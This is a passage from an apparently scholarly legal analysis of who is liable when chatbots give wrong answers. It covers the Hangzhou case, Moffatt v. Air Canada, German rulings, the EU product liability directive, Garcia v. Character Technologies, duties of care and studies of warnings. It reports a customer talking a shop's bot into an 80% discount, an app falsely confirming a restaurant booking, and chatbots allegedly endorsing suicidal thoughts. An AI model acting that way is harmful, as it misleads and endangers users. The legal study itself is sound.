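Consumers have also received official advice to be cautious. In late August the association warned them not to rely on AI output alone for prices, contract terms or legal liability, as *人工智能客服的“官方承诺”算数吗？* (2026) reports. Ma Shujuan (2026) argues in *人工智能不能成商家避责“挡箭牌”*, a commentary for the newspaper *Legal Daily*, that merchants should not hide behind their bots but also that customers should confirm important answers through another official channel. A merchant could cite such advice as evidence that relying on a bot is unreasonable, but a customer could reply that the merchant's own service bot is an official channel.

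Some customers plainly go too far. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount. The customer had reportedly spent an hour persuading the bot to create a discount and keep raising it, then used the code for an order worth thousands of pounds, which the shop cancelled. The bot belonged to the shop and the offer was definite, so the answers to Li's first two questions favour the customer. But a person who has to spend an hour persuading a bot has good reason to suspect that the shop would not agree. A court could reject the claim for that reason without deciding anything general about chatbots.

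### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known case in which a customer won is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late applications.

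Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. After months of emails, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline did not pay the refund.

Moffatt argued the case without a lawyer. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called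 it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, since customers had no reason to think one part of the website more trustworthy than another or to check the two against each other. Air Canada mentioned its contract terms but never produced them, so that defence failed. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The damages seem to be $20 too low. The two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the decision, and there is another $10 slip in the reduced fare for the outward flight.)

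Both decisions rejected the idea that a chatbot is a legal person, yet the company won in Hangzhou and lost in British Columbia, so the chatbot's legal status cannot explain the difference. Rivers compensated Moffatt for a loss caused by a careless statement, rather than holding Air Canada to a promise of a refund. His decision is therefore closer to Liang's tort claim than to the argument that the promise of ¥100,000 was binding.

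Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its fares and refunds, and the chatbot's answer was plausible because the airline did offer bereavement fares. Moffatt also bought tickets in reliance on that answer. Liang, by contrast, received an unlikely offer from a general-purpose chatbot after he had stopped believing it. Whether each chatbot was describing its own company's terms doesn't distinguish the cases as well, because although Liang's chatbot described someone else's campus, its offer concerned what its own provider would pay.

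Air Canada's chatbot may not have been generative. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employees could easily have scripted the reply, which contained a ready-made link to the fares page. If so, a court using the Hangzhou reasoning would have had no trouble treating the reply as the airline's own statement. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) therefore describes the decision as a small step beyond earlier law about pre-programmed tools.

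The two decisions differ on whether people should check a chatbot's answers. Rivers saw no reason why customers should double-check what a company's chatbot tells them. Xiao Wan, the Hangzhou judge, writes in 浙江法治报 that the public should never trust generated content blindly and should verify it from several sources. The facts explain much of this difference, since Liang could look at the college's official website, whereas Moffatt was already on the airline's. The cases are compatible, and *Moffatt* carries little weight as authority anyway. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

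### German decisions of 2026

A higher court has since taken a similar view of a company's chatbot. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a decision of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, about two doctors known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Their company's website chatbot had falsely told consumers that the two were specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer organisation sued under Germany's unfair competition law. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors responsible for its statements, whatever data it had drawn on. It prohibited the false claims and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

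DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for the output of chatbots on the companies' websites. Two cases are weak support for that. Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless, and the Hamm court ordered a business to stop misleading people rather than to pay for a loss.

A German ruling against Google from June 2026 goes further, because it concerned the AI summaries that appear above search results on any subject. According to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. That is harder to reconcile with the Hangzhou court's general attitude to warnings and checking, but it does not contradict the ruling on the promise. A false statement can count as a company's own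 under tort or competition law without being a promise the company must keep, and no court in these cases ordered a company to honour an offer its chatbot had made up.

In 2025 California enacted AB 316, which stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. DLA Piper presents the law as a way to block the third-party defence that failed in Germany and Canada. The law would probably not have helped Liang with the promise, because the Hangzhou company only had to deny that it had agreed to anything, which it could do without blaming the AI.

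### The restaurant booking in Zhenjiang

A case from May 2026 comes closer to the line than Liang's did. *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (*Legal Daily*, 2026) reports that on 18 May a consumer in Zhenjiang, Jiangsu province, asked an AI app to reserve a table at a restaurant. The app confirmed the reservation, gave the arrival time and number of guests, and told the customer to mention the app's name to the staff. The restaurant did not take bookings through AI apps and had no reservation. The app's customer service then explained that the platform could not pass information to third parties and had no real booking function.

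As in the Hangzhou case, the AI system has no legal status and nobody at the company intended to confirm a booking. But the customer's reliance looks much more reasonable, because booking a table is an ordinary request, plenty of apps can do it, and the customer acted on the confirmation by going to the restaurant. The false statement was also about what the app itself had just done, and although a provider cannot check every campus in China, it knows whether its own app can make a booking.

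When a *Legal Daily* reporter later tried the same app, it replied that it could not make a booking directly but could suggest ways to do so. The change shows that the company could correct this kind of answer once it knew of the problem, but not that it was careless before 18 May, since businesses often improve a service after something unexpected goes wrong.

The newspaper asked Zhang Linghan, head of the institute for AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, whether platforms can excuse such answers as hallucinations. Zhang supports safe harbours, which protect companies from liability if they take specified precautions, so that a few bad cases do not discourage new technology. But Zhang argues that a platform cannot excuse an answer as a hallucination if it has neglected its duty of care or induced users to rely on it unreasonably.

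The second condition adds to the Hangzhou court's test. The court asked whether social views and trade practice made Liang's trust reasonable, so a user who trusted too readily would fail that test. In Zhang's view, such a user might still have a claim if the provider had encouraged the misplaced trust, for instance by advertising an app that cannot make bookings as a personal assistant that handles them. The user would be claiming compensation rather than asking the provider to keep a promise.

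It is hard to decide what counts as inducement. Every chatbot that writes fluently and confidently invites some trust, and if that counted, providers would be liable for almost any convincing mistake. Advertising a function that does not exist is a much clearer case. The Zhenjiang confirmation falls between the two, because the app told the customer how to use a reservation it could not make. Nothing comparable happened to Liang, who had already found the mistake his chatbot was defending.

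## Service or product: whether the provider is liable without fault

If the Hangzhou court had classed the chatbot as a product, Liang's tort claim would have come under Article 1202 of the Civil Code, the product liability rule. The company could not then have defended itself by showing that it had taken care, just as the maker of a defective kettle that gives its owner an electric shock is liable however carefully it inspected its kettles.

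Chinese law also has a compromise, presumed fault, which applies only where a statute provides for it. The three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What the claimant proves | Whether being careful protects the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | Wrongful act, fault, loss, causation | Yes, and the claimant has to show carelessness |
| Presumed fault | Wrongful act, loss, causation | Yes, but the company has to show that it was careful |
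| Product liability | Defect, harm, causation | No |

Liang would probably have lost under any of the rules in the table. Article 41 of the Product Quality Law makes producers liable for injuries to people and for damage to property other than the product itself, and he alleged neither. The court also found no proof of loss and no causal link, and every rule requires both. The choice between service and product therefore matters much more to later claimants, especially people physically harmed by a chatbot's answer.

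### The court's four reasons

Article 2 of the Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale (经过加工、制作，用于销售的产品). It excludes construction projects and does not mention software.

The court started from the Interim Measures, which call generative AI a service. That is weak evidence that it isn't a product, because the Measures were written to regulate how companies run these systems, not to settle who pays for injuries. A business can also supply a product in the course of a service. Hospitals provide a service, but Article 1223 of the Civil Code still gives patients a claim for defective drugs and medical devices.

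浙江法治报 reports that the court gave four reasons besides the word itself: the service has no specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality; the information it generates is not usually highly dangerous; providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control that information; and liability without fault might overburden them and hold back the industry.

Article 2 does not require a product to have a specific use. String, kitchen knives and personal computers are all products, and each has many uses. A product does not need an inspection standard either. Article 46 defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or to other people's property. Failing to meet a national or industry safety standard is also a defect, but the general test applies even where no such standard exists.

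The court's point is stronger if it means that judges would struggle to tell a defective chatbot from a sound one. A single shock from a kettle is good evidence of a defect because kettles should never give shocks, but a single wrong answer proves much less because every general-purpose chatbot gives some. Researchers can measure error rates, but the results depend heavily on the questions they ask, and no accepted standard sets a tolerable rate. The fault rule does not remove this difficulty, because a judge deciding whether a company took enough care also needs some idea of how reliable a chatbot ought to be.

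The company has better arguments based on the wording of Article 2. "Processed or manufactured" suggests physical goods, and a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is never transferred to the user. Many chatbots are also free, so it is arguable whether companies make them "for sale". A court could answer that "sale" covers any commercial supply. The text seems open enough that a judge has to consider the purpose of product liability.

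The Civil Code has separate rules for highly dangerous activities, such as running nuclear plants and storing explosives. Providing information about a campus plainly does not fall under them. But product liability has never required high danger, and it applies to chairs and children's toys. A chatbot's lack of high danger is therefore not a reason to exclude it from product liability.

A stronger argument is that false information seldom causes the injuries and property damage that product liability covers. That is probably true of most questions people ask a chatbot, but not all. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a claim that ChatGPT gave a Florida pastor inaccurate medical advice, and that he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The Hangzhou court said "usually", which leaves room for such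 a case.

Product liability can make a company pay for harm it could not foresee or prevent. This seems unfair, but defenders of product liability think the company should pay. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle broke in a Californian waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor argued in a separate opinion that the manufacturer should be liable even without negligence, because it could anticipate some hazards and guard against others, as the public could not. He added that it could insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers.

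A chatbot company can measure how often its answers are wrong but cannot predict which ones will be, just as a bottler can count breakages without knowing which bottle will break next. If errors remain after the company has taken every reasonable precaution, the users who receive them bear the whole loss under the fault rule.

Strict liability, which means liability without fault, may also encourage more precautions. Suppose wrong answers cost a chatbot's users ¥10 million a year, and a new checking system would halve that for ¥2 million. If the law only requires measures common in the industry and no competitor uses the system, the company saves ¥2 million by leaving it out. Under strict liability it would pay ¥10 million without the system and ¥7 million with it, so it would install it. If the system cost ¥6 million, the company would leave it out under either rule, and strict liability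 would only change who bore the ¥10 million. (This assumes that every user who loses money can claim it, which is far from true in practice.)

The best reply is that users also have some control. They write the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Some can also check the answers very easily, as Liang could have done on the college's website. Full compensation would weaken their reason to check, though Article 1173 of the Code lets courts reduce damages when claimants contribute to their own harm. But a frightened patient or a child is much less able to check an answer. The provider's lack of control therefore supports strict liability at least as well as it supports the fault rule, and the user's control is the better argument for the court's conclusion.

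The court gave the burden on the industry as a policy reason against liability without fault. This reason has some legal support in Article 1166 of the Civil Code, which allows liability without fault only where legislation provides for it. If it is doubtful whether the Product Quality Law covers chatbots, a judge has good grounds to leave the extension to the legislature. But Article 1166 does not determine whether chatbots are products. If they are, legislation already provides for liability without fault, and a court has no general power to exempt an industry because the rule would be expensive.

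The size of the burden is also unclear. Neither 浙江法治报 nor the lawyers' analysis in CTILS includes an estimate. Product liability would not cover most purely financial losses, so providers would not have to pay for every wrong answer. They might have to pay for serious injuries, however, and one of the usual defences, in Article 41, would hardly help them. It protects a producer if the scientific knowledge available when the product entered circulation could not have revealed the defect. Everyone in the industry already knows about hallucinations, and the defence does not cover a known defect that is difficult to cure.

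### The judge's defence and the scholars' alternatives

Xiao Wan (肖芄), the judge who commented on the case in 浙江法治报, gives three reasons for the fault rule. First, traditional products have a definite physical form, function and range of risks, whereas each chatbot answer is unique and nobody can fully reproduce it. Second, heavy liability at an early stage of the technology could have a chilling effect. Third, the fault rule lets courts develop the duty of care case by case as the technology changes.

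The comparison with traditional products is the least convincing of these. It treats each answer as what the company supplies, but a claimant could equally well point to the model. A photocopier is a product even though it produces a different page for each user. The company likewise gives many users access to the same model, and a fault in the model may affect thousands of conversations in similar ways.

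Chinese commentators often share the worry about innovation. Li Shigong's article in *Beijing Review* quotes a *Workers' Daily* commentary warning that frequent penalties for hallucinations could stifle experimentation. The concern is reasonable, but it supports temporary or limited protection better than a permanent rule, because a rule that suits the first years of a technology may be too lenient on large companies with mature products.

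Xiao's last argument is the strongest. The whole industry learns from a finding of fault which precaution was missing, whereas it may learn from a strict-liability judgment only that somebody has to pay. Courts can also ask more of providers as better techniques become common. But both benefits depend on a steady supply of cases, and few people will sue over a loss of ¥9,999 if they must first prove what a technology company did wrong when the company holds nearly all the evidence.

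Presumed fault would deal with the problem of evidence without making the company pay for unavoidable errors. In Liang's case, the company would have had to prove that it had warned users and taken steps to improve accuracy. It seems to have produced evidence of both anyway, so the result would probably have been the same. Presumed fault would help users more when a company keeps poor records or refuses to explain how its system works.

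Cheng Xiao, the Tsinghua professor who approves of the judgment, says scholars strongly disagree about which liability rule should apply. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, an article on damages for harm caused by generative AI, divides them into supporters of fault liability, presumed fault, liability without fault, and different rules for different uses. Xu thinks product liability will usually apply when a company builds generative AI into a physical device such as a humanoid robot. That is a sensible minimum, but oddly, the same false instruction could then lead to strict liability if a robot acts on it and only to fault liability if a person reads it on a screen and does the same thing.

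Zhu proposes different liability rules for different types of claim. When a model generates false personal information, Zhu would presume fault if the defendant is a personal-information processor, meaning a company that decides why and how to handle people's data, and apply the ordinary fault rule to all other defendants. The presumption follows Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which already places the burden of proof on processors. It would not have helped Liang, because his complaint about a campus involved no personal information.

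Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* opposes extending product liability to AI and would keep fault as the general rule. Wu argues that calling an activity "high-risk" cannot by itself justify strict liability, and that fault lets judges assess each party's conduct in more detail. This is a good objection to one rule for everything from medical devices to poetry generators, but it is less persuasive against strict liability that compensates only physical harm. The Supreme People's Court has since addressed both fault and AI products in its Opinions of September 2026.

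### The European directive

The European Union has made the opposite choice about software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, mention AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's phone or on the company's servers, so a European provider could not avoid these rules by calling its chatbot a service.

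According to the European Parliament's summary, the Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. No court has yet applied it to a chatbot.

The same recital that includes AI systems also states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. This follows a 2021 decision of the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper, *VI v. KRONE*. A health column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on an aching foot for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the error was in the advice, not in the printed paper.

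A chatbot does not fit this division neatly. Its answer is information, like the horseradish column, but the chatbot generates that answer by running, whereas an e-book contains text finished beforehand. According to the recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". If a chatbot told someone to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, that person could argue that the AI system malfunctioned. The provider would reply that the system ran normally and only the information was wrong. Both readings are plausible, and the Court of Justice will probably have to choose between them.

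If a provider had placed Liang's chatbot on the European market after the starting date, he would have cleared the first hurdle, since the software would be a product. He would then have met three others:

- The provider would argue that a false statement about a campus is information, and the horseradish case would support it.
- A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A wrong answer about a campus does not endanger anyone's safety.
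- The Directive covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A missed application and the cost of checking information fall outside all of these.

Even if a court had rejected the provider's argument about information, Liang could not have recovered anything, because another recital lists pure economic loss among the kinds of harm that do not by themselves lead to liability. Better proof of his expenses would not have changed the result.

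He might still have had a claim under a member state's ordinary law, because the European Union text leaves in place national claims based on contract or fault. A court hearing such a claim would have had to decide much the same questions as the Hangzhou court, including whether the company had broken an obligation and whether he had lost anything.

The Directive would help a claimant with a physical injury far more. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. It must also presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Claimants in China must overcome that difficulty themselves under the rule the Hangzhou court applied.

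### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

An American judge tried to separate a chatbot's design from its words in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal Middle District of Florida largely refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

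The company argued that the app was a service. Conway noted that American courts do not usually treat ideas, words or images as products, and that they had rejected product liability claims over a violent video game and over *Dungeons & Dragons*. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had allowed a claim that the design of Lyft's ride-hailing app distracted a driver, who then hit someone. That claim was about how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

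Garcia's complaint made both kinds of allegation. She objected to sexual conversations and to the characters' remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

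Age checks are easy to separate from a chatbot's text, but human mannerisms are not, since they appear largely in its wording. The reasoning about what made the conversations possible is even harder to limit. The false answer Liang received was possible only because the company had designed a model whose answers are sometimes guesses. If that were enough, a claimant could describe every wrong answer as a design defect, and the exclusion for ideas would cover very little.

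Under a narrower test, the claimant would have to identify a feature that the company could change for all users, whatever a particular answer contained. Liang might then have argued that the chatbot should decline to answer when it finds no reliable source. This complaint is more specific than "the answer was false", but he would still have had to prove harm, and American product liability law generally excludes purely financial loss too.

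In older American cases about books and charts, whether information counted as a product could depend on its type. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It distinguished earlier cases about aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. A general-purpose chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains history and the chart when it calculates a drug dose, so there is a fair argument for applying different rules to different uses.

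Conway also differed from the Hangzhou court about control. She found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Conway was considering the general risk from an app, on facts she had to assume, while the Hangzhou judges were considering how well a provider can predict particular answers. A company may well be able to control the general risk without being able to control particular answers.

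### American law after *Garcia*

In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle Garcia's suit before trial, along with suits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Court documents did not disclose the terms (Associated Press, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported the chatbot company's collapse that October. Although strict liability makes a judgment easier to win, it does not help a claimant collect from an insolvent company.

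Lawyers read the surviving decision differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents it as confirmation that courts are extending design-based product liability to AI systems. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still an open question whether the chatbot was a product. The second reading is safer because, although Conway called the app a product for some of the claims, this was one trial judge's preliminary ruling. The settlement then prevented both a trial and an appeal on the point. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this could give claimants false hope, or that such suits could overwhelm the AI industry.

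On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy signed an order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) that coordinates pending suits against OpenAI from across California. The National Law Review counts twelve suits, with allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on harming themselves. Despite the cases' name, the order does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In separate suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

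Claimants can sometimes win without product liability. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to those features. The verdict shows that a fault rule does not always protect technology companies from serious claims, but a Chinese user with only a chat record would have much less evidence than the American jury, which had access to the companies' internal documents.

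The Florida pastor's suit would test these distinctions better than Liang's did, because it combines false information with an alleged physical injury. Under the Hangzhou approach, the pastor would need to prove that OpenAI was careless. Under the European directive, the injury would qualify for compensation, and the parties would argue about whether the advice was information or a software malfunction. On Conway's reasoning, the pastor would have to trace the harm to a feature of the app, perhaps the lack of a safeguard that sends people with dangerous symptoms to a doctor.

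## Duty of care: what the provider had to do about wrong answers

Under the fault rule, the Hangzhou court had to decide which precautions a chatbot company owes its users, and it settled on three. The company had to review strictly for content that the law prohibits, tell users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and use industry-standard techniques to make answers more accurate. The strictness of these duties can change over time. According to CTILS, the court placed them in a "dynamically adjustable framework" and relied on dynamic systems theory (动态系统论), a method from Austrian private law.

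### The dynamic system

Walter Wilburg, a law professor at the University of Graz, developed the theory in the 1940s. He thought judges weigh several elements rather than check fixed conditions like those of Article 1165(1). His elements included the danger the defendant created, any fault on the defendant's side, and the defendant's ability to bear or insure the loss. A strong element can make up for a weak one.

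Suppose a court scored danger and fault from 0 to 10, though no judge actually calculates this way. With fixed conditions, it might require a fault score of at least 5, whatever the danger. With a dynamic system, it might require the two scores to add up to at least 10. Under the dynamic system, a quarry that blasts rock very carefully (danger 9, fault 1) would have to pay for the damage, and so would a cyclist who carelessly leaves a bicycle across a dark path (danger 2, fault 8). With fixed conditions, only the cyclist would have to pay.

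According to Xie Gen and Ban Tianke's *被误解和被高估的动态体系论* (2017), Chinese civil lawyers first encountered the idea in translations from Japanese early this century, and it became much more influential after European scholars built their model code, the Principles of European Tort Law, around it. Under Article 4:102 of the Principles, the standard of care depends on factors including the value of the interest at stake, the danger of the activity, the defendant's expected expertise, the foreseeability of the damage, any special reliance between the parties, and the cost of precautions.

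When a user asks about a campus, the interest at stake is modest and the danger is slight, which favours light precautions. The provider's expertise favours heavier ones, and so does foreseeability, since every provider knows that its chatbot will sometimes invent facts. If a parent asks for a child's dose of a medicine, the interest at stake is far more valuable, so a court could expect costlier precautions from the same company.

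Article 998 of the Civil Code, on personality rights, contains a trace of the theory. Wang Liming (2020), in *民法典人格权编中动态系统论的采纳与运用*, lists the article's factors as both parties' occupations, the reach of the conduct, the degree of fault, and the purpose, manner and consequences of the defendant's conduct. Wang thinks that the article adopts the dynamic system for personality rights other than physical ones such as life and health, and that judges should weight the factors in the order the Code lists them. Zhu Xiaofeng, in *論人格權侵權責任認定中的構成要件與利益權衡*, disagrees that the Code went so far and argues that fixed conditions still govern many personality-rights cases, especially where legislation already describes a typical infringement.

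Liang's claim involved no personality right, so Article 998 did not apply. The court borrowed the article's method of weighing factors but used it only to decide the duty of care, which is one part of an ordinary tort claim. It could therefore still require Liang to prove every element.

Xie and Ban mainly complain that Chinese scholars praise the theory for its flexibility and forget that Wilburg also meant it to restrain judges. It can only do that if judges have a settled list of factors and a benchmark for how much is enough (the total of 10 in the example above), but legislation usually supplies no benchmark. The published accounts of the Hangzhou reasoning give no weights or threshold either, though Cheng Xiao's comment in 浙江法治报 mentions the level of technical measures and the effect of the content among "various factors". A company's lawyers could not work out from these accounts how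 much more care a tutoring app owes than a general chatbot. The three duties are more useful to them because each requires something a company can do and later prove.

### Content that the law prohibits

Article 4(1) of the Interim Measures prohibits generating content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene. It also prohibits "false and harmful information", but a false answer falls into this category only if it is also harmful and forbidden by legislation. An invented earthquake warning might qualify, since Chinese criminal law punishes people who make up disaster reports and spread them online. According to 黎, the court held that providers have a strict duty to review for prohibited content, but no general duty to review what their systems generate.

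Cheng interprets the duty about prohibited content as a duty of result and the duty about accuracy as a duty of conduct. A courier who guarantees delivery by noon breaks a duty of result by arriving at one o'clock, however carefully they drove. A doctor usually owes a duty of conduct, so a patient's death does not by itself show that the doctor did anything wrong. On Cheng's reading, a provider is at fault as soon as its model generates prohibited content, but it is at fault for a false statement about a campus only if it failed to make reasonable efforts.

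Cheng may be going further than the court did. The summaries describe a strict duty to *review*, which is a duty of conduct rather than of result. A duty of result would also fit badly with the court's reason for choosing the fault rule, which was that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what their models generate. The model produces prohibited text by the same process as it produces a false answer about a campus, so if lack of control excuses the company for the false answer, it should also be considered when the text is prohibited.

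There is still a good argument for being stricter about prohibited content than about wrong answers. A filter can often recognise praise for a terrorist attack from the words alone, whereas checking whether a college has a campus in a particular town requires outside information. This justifies holding the filter to a high standard, but not expecting perfection, particularly when users deliberately try to get around it.

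China's technical rules do not require perfection either. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee required a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and required at least 90% of its sampled answers to pass a safety check. A recommended national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Under a duty of result, a provider could be at fault many times a day even if its model comfortably passed such tests. A very demanding duty of conduct seems easier to reconcile with the tests.

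### Notice of the service's limits

The duty to warn has a basis in two articles of the Interim Measures. Article 4(5) covers transparency as well as accuracy, and Article 10 requires providers to disclose who and what their service is for and to help users understand it. The accounts do not identify which provision the court relied on, but they agree on what the duty requires. A provider must tell users, in a place where they will see it, that AI generates the answers and that the answers may be inaccurate. It must also give an immediate, explicit warning in certain serious situations.

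The company showed that it had placed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface. The interface notice is the best evidence that Liang was warned, because only that notice would have been in front of him while he was reading the answer. Few people read user agreements, and he had probably seen the welcome page well before he asked about the college. Companies often change their interfaces, so a court needs to know what a user saw on a particular day. Ivy Liang, the lawyer at Gowling WLG, sensibly advises providers to keep dated versions of their warnings and terms.

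Whether a college application deserved an immediate warning depends on which account of the judgment one follows. 浙江法治报 says the duty applies in specific situations involving "major interests" (重大利益), while Song and Wang say it applies to professional queries about personal or property safety. Choosing a college involves a major interest by almost any ordinary standard, but it does not endanger anyone's person or property.

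The court evidently did not require such a warning, since it found the company's notices sufficient and no account mentions a warning in the conversation. That fits the narrower wording better. But there are strong reasons to include college applications. Candidates normally sit the national examination once a year and have only a few days to submit their choices, so they may not be able to correct a mistake. A provider can also expect a surge of such questions every June and could easily detect words such as "campus" and "application".

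The main objection is that people stop noticing warnings that appear all the time. If questions about colleges deserve one, so do questions about jobs, leases, visas and exams, and soon most useful answers would carry a warning. Liang was also asking about a fact he could check within minutes, rather than which college to choose. On balance the court's result seems defensible, but a link to the college's admissions page would have taken the company little effort and been more useful than another sentence about possible errors.

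Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to follow a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, and the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other departments issued that March. A chatbot's text needs a visible label stating that AI generated it, either at the beginning, end or another suitable point in the text, or in the interface around it. Generated files also need a hidden label in their metadata that identifies the provider.

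These rules came into force two months after Liang's conversation, and they would hardly have helped him. The labels they require show where a text came from, not how reliable it is, and Liang already knew he was talking to a chatbot. They are more useful to people who come across generated text elsewhere, for example if another user copies the description of the campus into an admissions forum.

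The 2024 document behind GB/T 45654-2025 is closer to the court's concern. Under it, providers were to disclose the limitations of their service somewhere easy to find, such as the home page or the service agreement, which are much the same places the court accepted. Tao Qian, a law professor interviewed by *Legal Daily*, wants further national standards that spell out how model developers and service providers should each carry out their duties. In Liang's case one company was both, but many chatbots run on another company's model.

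### Whether people heed warnings

The court considered whether the notices were conspicuous but did not ask whether they changed users' behavior. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a general notice usually has little effect on it.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a notice like the one in Hangzhou. Its first experiment divided 603 American adults into six groups, four of which read a one-sided article defending trickle-down economics under ChatGPT's name. One of those four groups then saw ChatGPT's own notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This group did not trust AI significantly less than readers who saw no notice, and it relied on the article's claims just as much. A statistical comparison favoured "no effect" on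 reliance by nearly six to one, but the evidence about trust was much less clear.

A longer passage explaining why AI systems make errors lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce their reliance on the article. In a second experiment, with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues told some readers afterwards that fact-checkers had found the article misleading, and gave some of the criticisms of its argument. This reduced reliance on the article, and combining it with the explanation reduced reliance further. A chatbot company, however, can correct a specific error only once it knows about it.

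*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reported a more encouraging result with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was deliberately wrong on about half of the logic questions, and answered again. Below the advice, some participants saw a reminder to verify it.

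The researchers divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people cannot tell the two apart. On the logic questions, the reminder was the only one of three measures that raised the ratio significantly. On the jar task, people with the reminder moved less towards the advice but were no better at telling good advice from bad. The reminder did not significantly improve the accuracy of final answers on either task.

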